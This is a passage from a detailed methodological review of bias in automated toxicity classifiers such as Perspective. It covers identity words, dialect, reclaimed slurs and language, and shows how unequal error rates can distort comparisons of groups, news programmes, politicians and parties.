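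Borkan and colleagues applied the measures to Perspective's first version and its sixth, which Jigsaw had built with the repair described above. On the template sentences, the BPSN AUC rose from 0.43 to 0.91 for "homosexual", from 0.67 to 0.98 for "lesbian" and from 0.57 to 0.84 for "gay". The 0.43 means that in the first version, harmless sentences containing "homosexual" scored higher than toxic sentences about someone else more than half the time. The subgroup AUC for "homosexual" was already 0.98 in that version, so Perspective almost always ranked toxic sentences with the word above harmless ones, but it scored both too high.

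These measures suit a moderator better than a researcher who compares averages, because a harmless comment can score too high and still rank below the toxic ones. Borkan and colleagues therefore added the average equality gap, which compares the scores of harmless comments about a group with those of other harmless comments. In the sixth version, all three AUCs for the word "black" were 1.0, but a harmless sentence with "black" still scored higher than another harmless sentence about 82 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for an unbiased model. In the first version the figure was about 76 percent, so this bias grew slightly while the AUCs improved. A group that often writes about being Black would still have had an average score that was too high.

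Real comments showed more bias than the templates. Borkan and colleagues had raters mark the identities mentioned in 450,000 comments, including comments that contain no listed word, such as those about same-sex marriage. The sixth version of Jigsaw's classifier did better than the first on comments under 100 characters, where Jigsaw had added most of its harmless text, but results changed much less across comments of all lengths. Scores for comments about Black and Asian people did not improve, and Jigsaw had added no harmless text for those groups.

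Some of the high scores were correct. Raters judged as toxic 28 percent of the comments that mentioned gay people, against 8 percent of all comments. A forum where people discuss sexuality will therefore probably have more real abuse and more false positives than a gardening forum, and the toxicity score alone is not enough to tell the abuse from the false positives.

Later tests still found the bias, though it was weaker. Jiang and Vosoughi queried Perspective again in 2020 and found that the well-known sentences scored better, but they kept finding errors in ordinary tweets. AlgorithmWatch's *Automated moderation tool from Google* compared 198 phrases in English, French and German. "As a Black woman, I agree with the previous comment" scored 32 percent, and the same sentence with "French man" scored 3 percent. Neither would be flagged at the usual thresholds, but the gap would still raise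 a group's average score.

### Dialect

Many Black Americans, in some settings, use African-American English, a dialect with its own grammar and vocabulary, and people of other backgrounds use it too. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) found in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* that Perspective scored "I saw him yesterday" at 6 percent for toxicity and "I saw his ass yesterday" at 95 percent, though the two sentences mean the same in the dialect.

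Sap and colleagues traced classifiers' bias against African American English to the human labels used to train them. They took two collections, of about 25,000 and 100,000 tweets, that crowdworkers had labelled for offensive or abusive language, and used an existing statistical model to estimate how likely each tweet was to be in the dialect. That estimate had a correlation of 0.42 with the label "offensive" in the smaller collection and 0.35 with "abusive" in the larger. A classifier they trained on the smaller collection wrongly labelled 46.3 percent of the inoffensive tweets in the dialect as offensive, compared with 9.0 percent of the inoffensive tweets in white-aligned English, their term for the English typical of white users.

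Overall accuracy did not show this. The same classifier was right about 94.3 percent of the dialect tweets and 87.5 percent of the white-aligned ones, so someone who checked only accuracy would have concluded that it worked better for the dialect. Its accuracy was higher on the dialect tweets because crowdworkers had labeled nearly all of those in the collection offensive. The error rates imply that at most about 12 percent had any other label. A classifier that guesses "offensive" for such tweets will usually be right.

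Sap and colleagues also ran this classifier on tweets by people who had reported their race in a survey. It labelled tweets by African-American authors offensive about 1.5 times as often as those by white authors. Sap and colleagues interpret this as bias because they assume that tweets are, on average, equally toxic across dialects. A researcher who compares groups cannot assume this, because the study is meant to find out whether it is true. The 46 and 9 percent figures are stronger evidence because they are based only on tweets that people had judged inoffensive. If the crowdworkers were too quick to call tweets in the dialect offensive, the true gap is larger.

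Perspective itself showed the same pattern in a December 2018 test, but the strength of the pattern depended heavily on which tweets were used. The correlation between Perspective's score and the dialect was 0.31 and 0.45 on the two labelled collections, but only 0.06 on 100,000 random tweets. The score's correlation with self-reported race was 0.04. If about one tweet in ten came from a Black author, a correlation of 0.04 puts the two groups' average scores about a seventh of a standard deviation apart. That gap is small, but it would easily be statistically significant with thousands of tweets.

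Telling raters about a tweet's dialect changed their judgement. Sap and colleagues had crowdworkers rate 1,351 tweets, with five ratings each. One set of workers saw only the text, another also saw its probable dialect, and a third saw the author's probable race.

| What workers saw | Dialect tweets judged offensive to someone | Dialect tweets judged offensive to the worker |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 42.5% | 26.9% |
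| Text and probable dialect | 33.1% | 23.2% |
| Text and probable race | 30.1% | 18.0% |

The drop may overstate how much the workers came to understand. Their instructions also included a note that certain words are harmless in African-American English, and some workers may have just followed the hint or tried not to seem prejudiced. About three quarters of the workers were white, and raters' beliefs also affect labels. Still, adding one line of information to the rating page removed roughly a quarter of the "offensive to someone" labels.

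Dan Keyserling, then Jigsaw's chief operating officer, welcomed the research. He told Fortune that Jigsaw was working with Sap's team and acknowledged that Perspective was susceptible to bias (Vanian 2019, *Google’s Hate Speech Detection A.I. Has a Racial Bias Problem*). He did not say whether Jigsaw would tell its raters about dialect. He pointed to earlier progress on words such as "gay" and "black", but adding harmless sentences with those words does not correct how Perspective scores "his ass".

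Resende, Nery and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive View of the Biases of Toxicity and Sentiment Analysis Methods*, tested toxicity and sentiment tools together, which shows whether switching from one kind to the other avoids the problem. They scored pairs of sentences with similar meanings. In the first pair below, the dialect version replaces "friends" with a reclaimed form of the n-word (one that the people it once targeted now use among themselves) and respells two other words.

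| Sentence | Perspective (0 to 1) | Detoxify (0 to 1) | VADER, negative share (0 to 1) | Flair sentiment (-1 to +1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "All my friends on the porch and never in the house" | 0.24 | 0.00 | 0 | +0.98 |
| The same in the dialect | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0 | -0.73 |
| "I can't forget you" | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0 | +1.00 |
| "Cant fuhgit you" | 0.24 | 0.76 | 0 | +0.91 |

Flair, a machine-learning sentiment tool, went from strongly positive to strongly negative on the first pair. Changing only the spelling raised Detoxify's score from 0.03 to 0.76. A version of Detoxify trained to reduce bias against identity words did little better with the respelling, at 0.53. It also scored "You're black" at 0.89 and "You're white" at 0.25.

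VADER gave every sentence 0, which Resende and colleagues count in its favour. They are right that a word list cannot pick up a prejudice against words it does not contain, but it also misses praise and insults in those words. If a dialect's usual words for liking and disliking things are not on VADER's list, the dialect's speakers will look neutral however they feel, and a group comparison will understate both their enthusiasm and their anger.

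The top fifth of tweets without dialect expressions had Perspective scores of at least 0.25, while the top fifth of tweets with at least one such expression scored about 0.55 or more. The gaps were smaller in YouTube film reviews and recorded interviews. Excluding sentences with any of 363 swear words did not noticeably change the results, so swearing is not the whole cause.

The weak point of the study by Resende and colleagues is how they identified the dialect. They counted expressions from a dictionary of more than 1,800 entries, many of which must also be everyday words elsewhere, because white interviewees in Ohio used about 480 of them per interview and Black interviewees about 434. Comparing sentences with and without these expressions therefore doesn't quite compare dialects. The matched pairs avoid this problem, but there are only a few.

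### Mock insults and reclaimed slurs

Reclaimed words account for some of the dialect bias. In the larger of Sap and colleagues' two collections, the dialect's correlation with the label "hateful" was 0.14. Leaving out tweets that contained either of two reclaimed spellings of the n-word lowered it to 0.05. The correlation with "abusive" did not fall, so it came from other words.

Irony and group membership combine most clearly in the tweets of drag performers. Dias Oliva and colleagues (2021) used Perspective to score the tweets of well-known American drag queens, white nationalists and politicians. Many of the drag queens scored as more toxic than the white nationalists. Hartmann and colleagues cite the study as evidence that Perspective flags LGBTQ posts and reclaimed slurs too often.

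Two invented posts show how this can happen. A drag queen writes to a friend, "That wig is a crime scene, bitch. See you at brunch." A white nationalist writes, "We only want our grandchildren to grow up among their own people." The first contains a swear word and an insult, but the friend will enjoy it. The second contains nothing that Perspective would have learned to associate with abuse, though its author wants everyone else's grandchildren removed. If these posts are typical of their authors, the drag queen's average toxicity score will be too high and the white nationalist's too low. Both errors make the drag queen look more toxic relative to the white nationalist, so they can reverse the ranking.

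The insult is friendly because both people belong to a circle where trading insults shows affection. Resende and colleagues note that such speech may also be a defence against hostility its speakers face elsewhere. Perspective receives only the text, so its score cannot reflect any of this.

The study does not show that Perspective was wrong about every account. White nationalists who want to keep a public account have a reason to avoid open slurs, so their tweets may well contain less rude wording than a drag queen's. Perspective's ranking could be correct about who swears more, but reading the score as a measure of hostility is an error. The result may not apply to anonymous extremists, who have less to lose from being openly abusive.

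### Language

Nogara, Pierri and colleagues (2024) found in *Toxic Bias* that Perspective scored German text higher than the same text in other languages. In September 2022, they first scored about 2.7 million tweets sent in eleven European countries from 2018 to 2021. The median score was 0.075 in German-speaking countries and 0.023 in the others. This difference alone is weak evidence of bias, because Germans, Austrians and Swiss might be ruder on Twitter.

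To hold the content constant, they machine-translated German tweets about Covid vaccines into English and scored both versions in late 2023. The median score was 0.132 in German and 0.012 in English. Translation software may soften insults, which could produce the same gap, so they also translated Italian tweets into both German and English and got similar results. German summaries of Wikipedia articles also scored higher than English ones, and a cultural difference in rudeness is unlikely to show up in encyclopedia entries.

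Nogara and colleagues then simulated a platform that removes every tweet above a threshold. On a sample of 10,000 German tweets, the German scores led to a median of about 430 percent more removals across thresholds than the English scores. At a threshold of 0.7, they led to ten times more. A researcher who counted posts above 0.7 in a German and an English forum would likewise overcount toxic German posts relative to English ones.

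They also report that the gap between a tweet's German and English scores grows with the German score (correlation 0.9), and conclude that the bias is worse for more toxic tweets. The correlation is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because the gap is the German score minus the English one. Most English scores were close to zero, so a high German score would usually mean a large gap.

Nogara and colleagues did not find the cause. Ten exact values made up more than 10 percent of the scores for tweets from German-speaking countries, while scores for other languages were spread smoothly. This suggests a technical fault. Letters such as ä and ö did not explain it, nor did any particular words. The fault was present in both 2022 and 2023, so country comparisons from those years need rechecking. They list earlier studies that may be affected, including one that found German Telegram messages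 about the QAnon conspiracy theory more toxic than English ones.

Classifiers can score abuse too low in languages other than English. Hartmann and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which an abusive Hindi word scored 0.10 and the same insult in English scored 0.97. The effect of identity words on scores also varies by language. AlgorithmWatch tested a harmless remark in which the speaker calls himself a gay man, and it scored 30 percent in English, 71 percent in German and 5 percent in French. A comparison of gay men's posts in Berlin and Paris would have combined both biases.

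### Authors and targets

Jiang and Vosoughi had crowdworkers guess the race, age and gender of 3,000 Twitter users from their profiles, then scored up to 3,200 tweets from each user. The scores differed significantly between races and between most age groups, but not between men and women. Jiang and Vosoughi think swearing explains most of these differences, since people of different races and ages swear at different rates.

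Their statistics cannot establish how large the differences are, because with so many tweets almost any gap is statistically significant, and tweets by one person are not independent of each other. Some of the workers' guesses about race must also have been wrong. The individual tweets they print are more informative. "Stay the fuck at home! Hahah" scored 0.95, while a tweet that called immigrants "INVADERS" scored 0.47 and one that used a racial slur for the congresswoman Maxine Waters scored 0.34. Nakka (2025), *An Evaluation of the Google Perspective API by Race and Gender*, is also relevant to comparisons by race or gender.

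A classifier's score can depend as much on the person a post is about as on its author. *Perturbation Sensitivity Analysis to Detect Unintended Model Biases* (2019) put different celebrities' names into the sentence "I hate ___" and scored each version with a toxicity model and a sentiment model.

| Name | Toxicity (0 to 1) | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|
| Justin Timberlake | 0.90 | -0.30 |
| Katy Perry | 0.80 | -0.10 |
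| Taylor Swift | 0.74 | -0.40 |
| Rihanna | 0.69 | -0.60 |

The attack on Timberlake scored as the most toxic of the four and the attack on Rihanna as the least, but the sentiment model rated the attack on Rihanna the most negative. A study of which singer gets the worst abuse could reach opposite answers from the same posts, depending on the tool it used.

*Lost in Moderation* (2025), an earlier paper also led by Hartmann, audited five commercial moderation services and found that they flag some harmless content and miss some harmful content. Hartmann and colleagues cite it as finding that Perspective misses hate speech that relies on background knowledge and under-detects hate against marginalised groups. They also cite work showing that Perspective labels counterspeech (replies that object to hate) as hateful.

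Studies that use these classifiers will probably overstate the share of abuse written by Black or gay users, because the classifiers can mistake dialect, identity words and friendly insults for abuse. They will probably also understate the share aimed at these users, since much of that abuse is coded. A platform that measured both could conclude that its minority users write more abuse than they receive, even if they actually receive more.

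### A quick test with matched sentences

You can check a classifier for these biases in an afternoon by scoring pairs of sentences that differ only in a group word or a dialect feature. AlgorithmWatch's 198 phrases are a good model, except that "Black woman" and "French man" differ in two ways, and it is better to change one thing at a time.

| What changes | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
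| Identity word, harmless sentence | "I'm a straight man and I loved this film." | "I'm a gay man and I loved this film." |
| Identity word, offensive sentence | "Christians are ruining this town." | "Muslims are ruining this town." |
| Spelling | "I can't forget you." | "Cant fuhgit you." |
| Grammar | "He usually works late." | "He be working late." |
| Friendly swearing | "You look amazing, darling." | "You look amazing, bitch." |
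| Neutral word, for comparison | "I'm a short man and I loved this film." | "I'm a tall man and I loved this film." |

The test should use 20 or 30 sentences of each kind, preferably adapted from the posts under study, because developers may have fixed the well-known examples. Someone who speaks the dialect should write the dialect versions. The offensive pairs can catch scores that are too low for one target, which harmless sentences cannot reveal. The same version of the tool should score all the sentences on the same day.

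For each kind of pair, the researcher then calculates the median difference in score and counts the pairs whose scores fall on opposite sides of the study's threshold. The neutral pairs show how much a score moves when any word changes. If "tall" and "short" differ by 0.05 and "gay" and "straight" by 0.30, the identity words are skewing the score.

The test does not measure how much a bias distorts a comparison, because that depends on how often each group writes such sentences. If "gay" adds 0.30 to a score and appears in 2 percent of one group's posts and none of the other's, it raises the first group's average by only 0.006. If it appears in 20 percent, the average rises by 0.06, which can be larger than the difference under study.

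A classifier that passes a matched-pair test may still be biased. Borkan and colleagues found more bias in real comments than in templates. Matched pairs cover only the differences the researcher thought of, and they leave out sarcasm almost entirely, because a sarcastic attack depends on what came before it. They also cannot show which score is right. When "You look amazing, bitch" scores higher than "You look amazing, darling", the higher score is an error between friends but may be correct between strangers. Only people who have read the post in its thread can decide whether it is correct.

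## How unequal errors create, hide or reverse a difference

A classifier whose error rates differ between two groups can show a gap where none exists, or hide or reverse a real one. Each group's measured rate of offensive posts depends on its true rate and on the classifier's sensitivity and false-positive rate for that group.

### The formula

The measured rate is the share of a group's posts that the classifier flags, rightly or wrongly:

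measured rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × false-positive rate

Suppose groups A and B write 100,000 posts each, and careful readers would call 20 percent of A's posts offensive and 25 percent of B's. The classifier catches 80 percent of A's offensive posts but only 40 percent of B's, because A insults people openly while B prefers hostile sarcasm. It also flags 5 percent of each group's harmless posts.

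| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive posts | 20,000 | 25,000 |
| Offensive posts that the classifier flags | 16,000 | 10,000 |
| Harmless posts that the classifier flags | 4,000 | 3,750 |
| Measured rate | 20% | 13.75% |

B's measured rate is nearly a third lower than A's, although its true rate is a quarter higher. A's measured rate is right because its errors happen to cancel out, so a researcher who checked only A's total would find nothing wrong.

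With the same error rates, other true rates for B give other false conclusions.

| True rate, A | True rate, B | Measured rate, A | Measured rate, B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 20% | 12% | A gap that does not exist |
| 20% | 25% | 20% | 13.75% | The wrong order |
| 20% | 43% | 20% | 20% | No gap, although B is more than twice as offensive |

False positives can also create a gap. Suppose 20 percent of posts in each group are offensive and the classifier catches 80 percent of them in both, but B's members swear at each other in fun, so it flags 15 percent of their harmless posts, compared with 5 percent of A's. The measured rate is then 28 percent for B and 20 percent for A.

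Errors do less harm when their rates are the same in both groups. If the classifier had A's error rates for both groups in the first example, the measured rates would be 20 and 23.75 percent, so the order would be right but the gap would be 3.75 points instead of 5. With equal error rates, the measured gap is the true gap multiplied by the difference between the sensitivity and the false-positive rate, here 0.75. A mediocre classifier with equal error rates can therefore be safer for a comparison than a more accurate one with unequal error rates.

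Few groups attack people only through sarcasm, as B does in the example, but the order reverses whenever the classifier's sensitivity for B falls below 65 percent. If the classifier catches 80 percent of open insults and 40 percent of sarcastic attacks, that happens when more than three in eight of B's attacks are sarcastic. This gap is realistic, as the four classifiers that Metin and Keküllüoğlu tested caught about twice as many plain attacks as sarcastic ones.

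A large enough true difference still shows up when error rates are unequal. If 60 percent of B's posts were offensive, B's measured rate would be 26 percent, still above A's. Readers can judge a published comparison by working out how different the error rates would have to be to produce the reported gap. A smaller gap could result from a smaller, more ordinary difference in error rates.

### Why more posts do not help

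A confidence interval shows how much a result might vary across different samples of posts, but it assumes that the classifier's labels are correct. In the first example, the measured gap is 6.25 points in the wrong direction, whatever the sample size.

| Posts per group | Measured gap (A minus B) | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6.25 points | About 2.9 to 9.6 |
| 100,000 | 6.25 points | About 5.9 to 6.6 |
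| 10 million | 6.25 points | About 6.22 to 6.28 |

The true gap is -5 points, and none of the intervals comes close to it. Collecting more posts only makes the researcher more certain of the wrong answer. With ten million posts, error rates that differ by only 0.1 percentage points would produce a statistically significant gap between two identical groups.

### Fox, MSNBC and PBS

Hede and colleagues' comparison of three news programmes shows both kinds of error in real data. People rated MSNBC less civil than PBS, but Perspective ranked the two the other way round. The cause is easier to see in the turns, the stretches of speech by one person. A reader marked the particularly uncivil turns in 17 transcripts of each programme. Multiplying the published averages per transcript by 17 gives these totals.

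| Programme | Turns the reader marked as uncivil | Turns Perspective scored at 0.5 or above |
|---|---|---|
| Fox | 77 | 105 |
| MSNBC | 21 | 5 |
| PBS | 5 | 24 |

Perspective missed at least 16 of the 21 MSNBC turns that the reader had marked, so its sensitivity on that programme was at most 24 percent. On PBS, at least 19 of the 24 turns it flagged were ones that the reader had not marked. Together, the misses and false alarms reversed the difference between the programmes, though either kind of error alone would have more or less erased it. With only the misses, both programmes would have had about 5 flagged turns. With only the false alarms, MSNBC would have had at least 21 and PBS 24.

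The reader may have had a higher bar for rudeness than Perspective and left out some mildly rude turns on PBS, but the separate ratings of the snippets put the programmes in the same order as the reader did. The raters did not know why each snippet had been chosen, and they used four scales: polite to rude, friendly to hostile, cooperative to quarrelsome, and calm to agitated. The two raters of a snippet typically differed by about one point, which is as large as the gap between MSNBC and PBS, but such differences largely average out over 103 snippets. The scales cover more than rudeness, since a speaker can be agitated without offending anyone, so Perspective's scores differ from the ratings partly because they measure different things.

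Sarcasm accounts for the clearest misses. Besides Maddow's fireworks monologue, Hede and colleagues print two MSNBC passages about the president that people rated 7.50 and 7.75. Perspective scored them 0.12 and 0.15, lower than the average PBS snippet. In the passage rated 7.75, the speaker says the president doesn't read, suggests somebody read him the Constitution, and calls him "his majesty". People gave a similar rating, 8.13, to a Fox passage calling journalists "psychos" and "too stupid to listen", but Perspective scored it 0.80.

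The PBS turns show the opposite problem. In one, a teacher whose school had a shooting a year earlier called arming teachers the stupidest thing she had ever heard. In another, a victim of sexual abuse described a man as disgusting and evil. Both used harsh words on a programme that people rated as civil overall, and a classifier that gives weight to those words will raise the programme's score.

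Many ordinary words in news reporting also raised the score. For 17 identity words, including "gay", "Muslim" and "women", at least one neutral test sentence scored 0.5 or more. So did sentences with "killed", "shooting" and "rape". A list of words with a milder effect includes "Republicans", "voters", "abortion", "racism", "p.m." and the transcribers' note "LAUGHTER". At least one word from this milder list appeared in 1,708 PBS segments and 723 MSNBC segments. PBS's count may be higher partly because it has more speaking turns. That would still affect the number of flagged turns per transcript, since each extra turn is another chance of a false alarm.

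Hede and colleagues published their paper in April 2021, so they tested an older version of Perspective than the character-level model Jigsaw described in 2022. Their exact figures don't apply to later versions, but the pattern probably does, since the 2022 model also scored sarcastic attacks below harmless swearing when Piedras and colleagues tested it.

Perspective did put Fox first, as the raters had. Fox was far ahead of the other two programmes, and its speakers insulted people openly, which Perspective detects well. The comparison failed between the other two, which were closer together and differed in style.

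### Tweets by members of Congress

Studies of American politicians compare groups that are also fairly close together and may differ in style. In *Incivility Is Rising Among American Politicians on Twitter* (2022), Frimer, Aujla and colleagues used Perspective to score 1.3 million tweets, excluding retweets, that members of Congress wrote from 2009 to 2019. The average score rose from 11.8 to 14.5 on a scale from 0 to 100. The rise was steepest among liberal Democrats, and Frimer and colleagues say reactions to President Trump mostly explain this difference. In a press release, *American Politicians Have Become Less Civil on Twitter Over Time*, the Society for Personality and Social Psychology reported the same finding but said that reactions to Trump explained it "at least partly".

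The rise itself is fairly well supported. When the researchers compared each politician's tweets only with their other tweets, which removes any error that stays constant for that person, the yearly rise was still about 70 percent as large. Three other tools, which detect hate speech, uncivil words and swear words, generally gave similar results. The tweets' overall tone became less negative over the same years, so a researcher who used sentiment as a stand-in for civility would have reported an improvement.

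The headline increase of 23 percent is less meaningful, because Perspective's scores have no natural zero. In Hede and colleagues' test, neutral sentences with ordinary words averaged 0.09, or 9 points on Frimer's scale. If 9 is roughly the score of a perfectly civil tweet, the average's distance above that score nearly doubled, from 2.8 points to 5.5. The rise in points is the same whichever baseline is used, so it is the safer figure to quote.

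Whether liberal Democrats became ruder faster than everyone else depends on what "reactions to Trump" means. They may have insulted Trump, or they may have written about him and the subjects that came with his presidency in words that Perspective scores too high. "Trump", "racism" and "lies" are all on Hede and colleagues' list of words with a milder effect, each of which raised the average score of a neutral sentence by more than 2 points on Frimer's scale. If a member went from never using such words to using one in every third tweet, the member's average would rise by about 0.7 points even if the member was no ruder. The effect of one word is probably weaker in a full tweet than in a short test sentence. "Obama" is on the same list, so it will also have raised Republicans' scores somewhat before 2017. Topic words could therefore explain part of the Democrats' steeper rise but probably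 not all of it.

Frimer and colleagues checked Perspective against human judges. Its scores correlated at 0.63 with people's ratings of incivility (0.65 for Democratic judges and 0.58 for Republican ones), and its accuracy did not depend on the party of the politician or the judge. This is better evidence than most studies offer, but a correlation measures whether the scores rise and fall with people's ratings. If Perspective scored every Democratic tweet 3 points too high, its correlation with the ratings within each party would be the same, but the comparison between the parties would be off by 3 points. A better check for comparing the parties is the average error for each party in each year.

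The timing of the data also matters, because the series ends in 2019, when Democrats had been in opposition to a Republican president for almost three years. In *Incivility in Congressional Tweets*, Ballard, DeTamble and colleagues (2022) applied a different classifier, their own neural network, to every tweet by a member of Congress from 2009 to 2020. They found more incivility among members who were ideologically extreme, held safe seats or belonged to the opposition. None of these traits belongs permanently to one party. If opposition makes politicians ruder, a series that ends under a Republican president will make Democrats look worse than one that ends under a Democrat.

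PsyPost's *Democrats are disproportionately driving the rise in angry congressional tweets, study finds* describes research on anger, which is different because a politician can be angry about a policy without insulting anyone. Democrats expressed more anger, but Russell, one of the researchers, said "the magnitude isn't huge". The rise in anger began before Trump's presidency, so reactions to Trump cannot fully explain it.

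The strongest reason to doubt Perspective's use on Congress is its best F1 of 0.33, which Gervais, Dye and Chin measured in *Incivility or Invalidity?* (2025), according to Hartmann and colleagues. If precision and sensitivity were equal at that threshold, two thirds of the tweets Perspective flagged would be civil, and it would miss two thirds of the uncivil ones. The measured rate would still be exactly right because the two errors would cancel out, but a difference between the parties might only be a difference in whatever else Perspective flags.

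An F1 of 0.33 and a correlation of 0.63 can be compatible because F1 falls when the category being detected is rare. Suppose 3 percent of tweets are uncivil, and a tool catches half of them and wrongly flags 5 percent of the rest. Its F1 is then 0.32. On a collection in which half the tweets are uncivil, the same tool would have an F1 of 0.65. The two studies also used different judgements. Frimer and colleagues wanted to know whether observers would find a tweet rude or disrespectful, which is close to what Perspective's raters judged. Gervais and colleagues compared Perspective with coders' labels for political incivility, which may include attacks without a rude word.

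Comparing parties is also harder because incivility is rare. When 97 percent of tweets are civil, most flagged tweets can easily be false positives, so a small difference in the false-positive rate matters more than a large difference in sensitivity. If the tool in the last example wrongly flagged 4 percent of one party's civil tweets and 6 percent of the other's, two equally uncivil parties would have measured rates of 5.4 and 7.3 percent, and the second would look about a third more uncivil than the first.

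Frimer and colleagues averaged scores instead of counting flagged tweets, so the F1 result doesn't translate directly into an error in their averages. *Insult Politics in the Age of Social Media* (Motte, 2025) also gives some support to the scores. Motte scored 3 million congressional tweets from 2017 to 2022 with Perspective and had a language model label them using a definition of toxicity that excluded strong but respectful criticism. The two measures were highly correlated, and the main results held with either.

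That agreement does not show that either tool judged the parties equally well, because both could miss the same sarcastic tweet. Motte's own question, whether toxic tweets get more attention, depends less on equal errors. Motte compared tweets by the same politician in the same week and found that toxic ones got about 17 percent more likes. This design removes the constant part of Perspective's error for each politician, such as always scoring them too high, but a comparison of Democrats with Republicans does not.

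### Posts and replies in the 2024 election

Researchers comparing ordinary partisans also usually have to guess who belongs to which party. Singh, Mondal and Menczer (2026), in *F\*\*\* You Biden*, studied 261,501 posts on X about the 2024 presidential election and 2.4 million direct replies. They used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI language model, to label each post as Democratic, Republican or unsure, and Perspective to score its toxicity.

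| Comparison | Median scores | Cliff's delta |
|---|---|---|
| Republican posts and Democratic posts | 0.144 and 0.129 | 0.014 |
| Replies to Democratic posts and to Republican posts | 0.199 and 0.178 | 0.038 |
| Replies to Democratic posts, by Republicans and by Democrats | 0.237 and 0.156 | 0.162 |
| Replies to Republican posts, by Democrats and by Republicans | 0.263 and 0.164 | 0.193 |

Cliff's delta is the chance that a random post from the first group outscores one from the second, minus the chance of the reverse. It is 0 when the groups are alike and 1 when every post in the first group scores higher than every post in the second. The delta in the first row means that a random Republican post outscores a random Democratic one about 50.7 percent of the time, which is close to chance.

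The result is still statistically significant, with a p-value below one in a million, because there are so many posts. Singh and colleagues call the effect negligible, but their abstract describes Republican-leaning posts as "significantly more toxic", which a reader could easily take to mean a large difference. The medians differ by 0.015, less than a single word such as "voters" added to the score of a neutral sentence in Hede and colleagues' test. A slight difference in the parties' vocabulary or sarcasm could produce that gap or reverse it. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that Perspective may not capture ironic or coded language on X.

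The gap between replies to the other party's posts and replies within a party is much larger and appears in both directions, so vocabulary alone is a less likely explanation. But the party labels may have created some of the difference. GPT-4o-mini saw the original post, the reply and the author's profile, and its instructions listed a tone "angry at Democrats" as a sign of a Republican and the reverse as a sign of a Democrat. A furious reply to a Democratic post is therefore more likely to be labelled Republican than a calm one by the same person, so the labels partly depend on the tone being compared. Singh and colleagues reduced the problem by giving each author the label that most of their replies received, though that helps little with people who replied once.

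Sarcasm can also lead a classifier to assign people to the wrong party. "Great job, Joe, best economy ever" might be a supporter's praise or an opponent's jeer. When GPT-4o-mini classified users by party, its macro-F1 against human coders' labels was 0.73 on posts and 0.81 on replies. If its mistakes were unrelated to hostility, they would mix the two groups and shrink the measured difference between them. But if the model mistook polite sarcasm by Republicans for Democratic support, it would count Republican attacks as Democratic ones.

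One finding depends less on the toxicity scores. Accounts labelled Republican wrote 66 percent of the replies to Democratic posts, while accounts labelled Democratic wrote 29 percent of the replies to Republican posts. Singh and colleagues conclude that Democrats received more toxic replies because a much larger share of the replies to them came from the other party. This explanation depends on correct party labels, but it could hold even if both parties' replies were equally toxic.

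### Parties in 26 democracies

A study of parliaments shows how much a conclusion can depend on the tool, because its revised version repeats the analysis with a different one. The first version of *Elite Political Discourse has Become More Toxic in Western Countries* (Törnberg and Chueri, 2025) used Perspective to score nearly 18 million tweets by members of parliament in 17 countries. It found that toxicity nearly doubled over five years and that radical-right and opposition parties were the most toxic. The revised version covers 26 democracies from May 2017 to March 2022 and uses OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to score each tweet from 0 (civil) to 3 (extremely uncivil), counting scores of 2 and 3 as severe incivility. GPT-4.1 received only the text, not the author's party or country, so a party's reputation could not directly influence the labels.

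Törnberg and Chueri then repeated the revised analysis with Perspective. The table gives odds ratios, where above 1 means more incivility and below 1 means less. The figures in brackets are 95 percent intervals. If an interval includes 1, the data do not clearly show an effect in either direction.

| Factor | GPT-4.1 | Perspective | Same finding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| More populist party | 1.46 (1.29–1.65) | 1.14 (1.06–1.23) | Yes |
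| Party in government | 0.62 (0.53–0.71) | 0.82 (0.73–0.92) | Yes |
| Party further right on the economy | 1.15 (1.03–1.28) | 1.04 (0.97–1.10) | No |
| Later date | 1.15 (1.08–1.21) | 1.00 (0.97–1.03) | No |
| More democratic country | 0.84 (0.72–0.98) | 1.04 (0.86–1.25) | No |

The GPT-4.1 analysis counts severe tweets and the Perspective analysis uses average scores, so the sizes of the differences are not directly comparable, but their direction and intervals are. With both tools, populist parties are more uncivil than others, and parties in government are less uncivil than those in opposition.

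Törnberg and Chueri say that only two findings failed, the time trend and the link with democracy, and that Perspective's known faults would affect both. Perspective handles some languages badly, and countries with weaker democracies use those languages more often, which could distort a comparison between countries. But the finding about parties further right on the economy fails by the same standard, and it belongs to the analysis of parties, which Perspective was supposed to confirm. The study therefore supports a link between incivility and populism more firmly than one between incivility and right-wing economics.

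Their explanation for the missing time trend, that Perspective was retrained, is also incomplete. Retraining can distort a trend only if different versions of the tool scored the early and late tweets. It also doesn't explain why the first version of the paper found a clear rise with the same tool. The two analyses differ in their countries and statistical models, and either difference could explain the conflicting results. Retraining is less of a concern for GPT-4.1's labels, because Törnberg and Chueri produced them all in May 2026 with one fixed version. By those labels, severe incivility rose from about 2.7 percent of tweets in 2017 to 5.8 percent in 2021 and 2022.

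That figure leaves out most hostile sarcasm by design, because Törnberg and Chueri instructed GPT-4.1 to give mockery without a direct attack ("another brilliant idea from...") a score of only 1. A parliament that switched from sneering to open insults would therefore show a rise in severe incivility even if it were no more hostile. That does not seem to be what happened, since tweets with a score of 1 also became more common, rising from about 15 to 18 percent. When Törnberg and Chueri counted every score of 1 or more, populist parties were still more uncivil, though by less (an odds ratio of 1.25), and the gap between government and opposition widened (0.49). That would fit an opposition that mocks ministers more often than it insults them directly.

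They also checked whether GPT-4.1's errors differed between types of party, which few studies do. Human coders labelled 1,195 tweets without seeing the model's scores. The table shows the errors as shares of each party type's tweets in that sample.

| Party family | Tweets | Severe tweets that GPT-4.1 missed | Other tweets that it called severe | Net undercount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radical right | 141 | 13.5% | 6.4% | 7.1 points |
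| Liberal | 176 | 14.2% | 4.0% | 10.2 points |
| Social democratic | 305 | 9.5% | 2.6% | 6.9 points |
| Conservative | 304 | 8.6% | 4.9% | 3.7 points |

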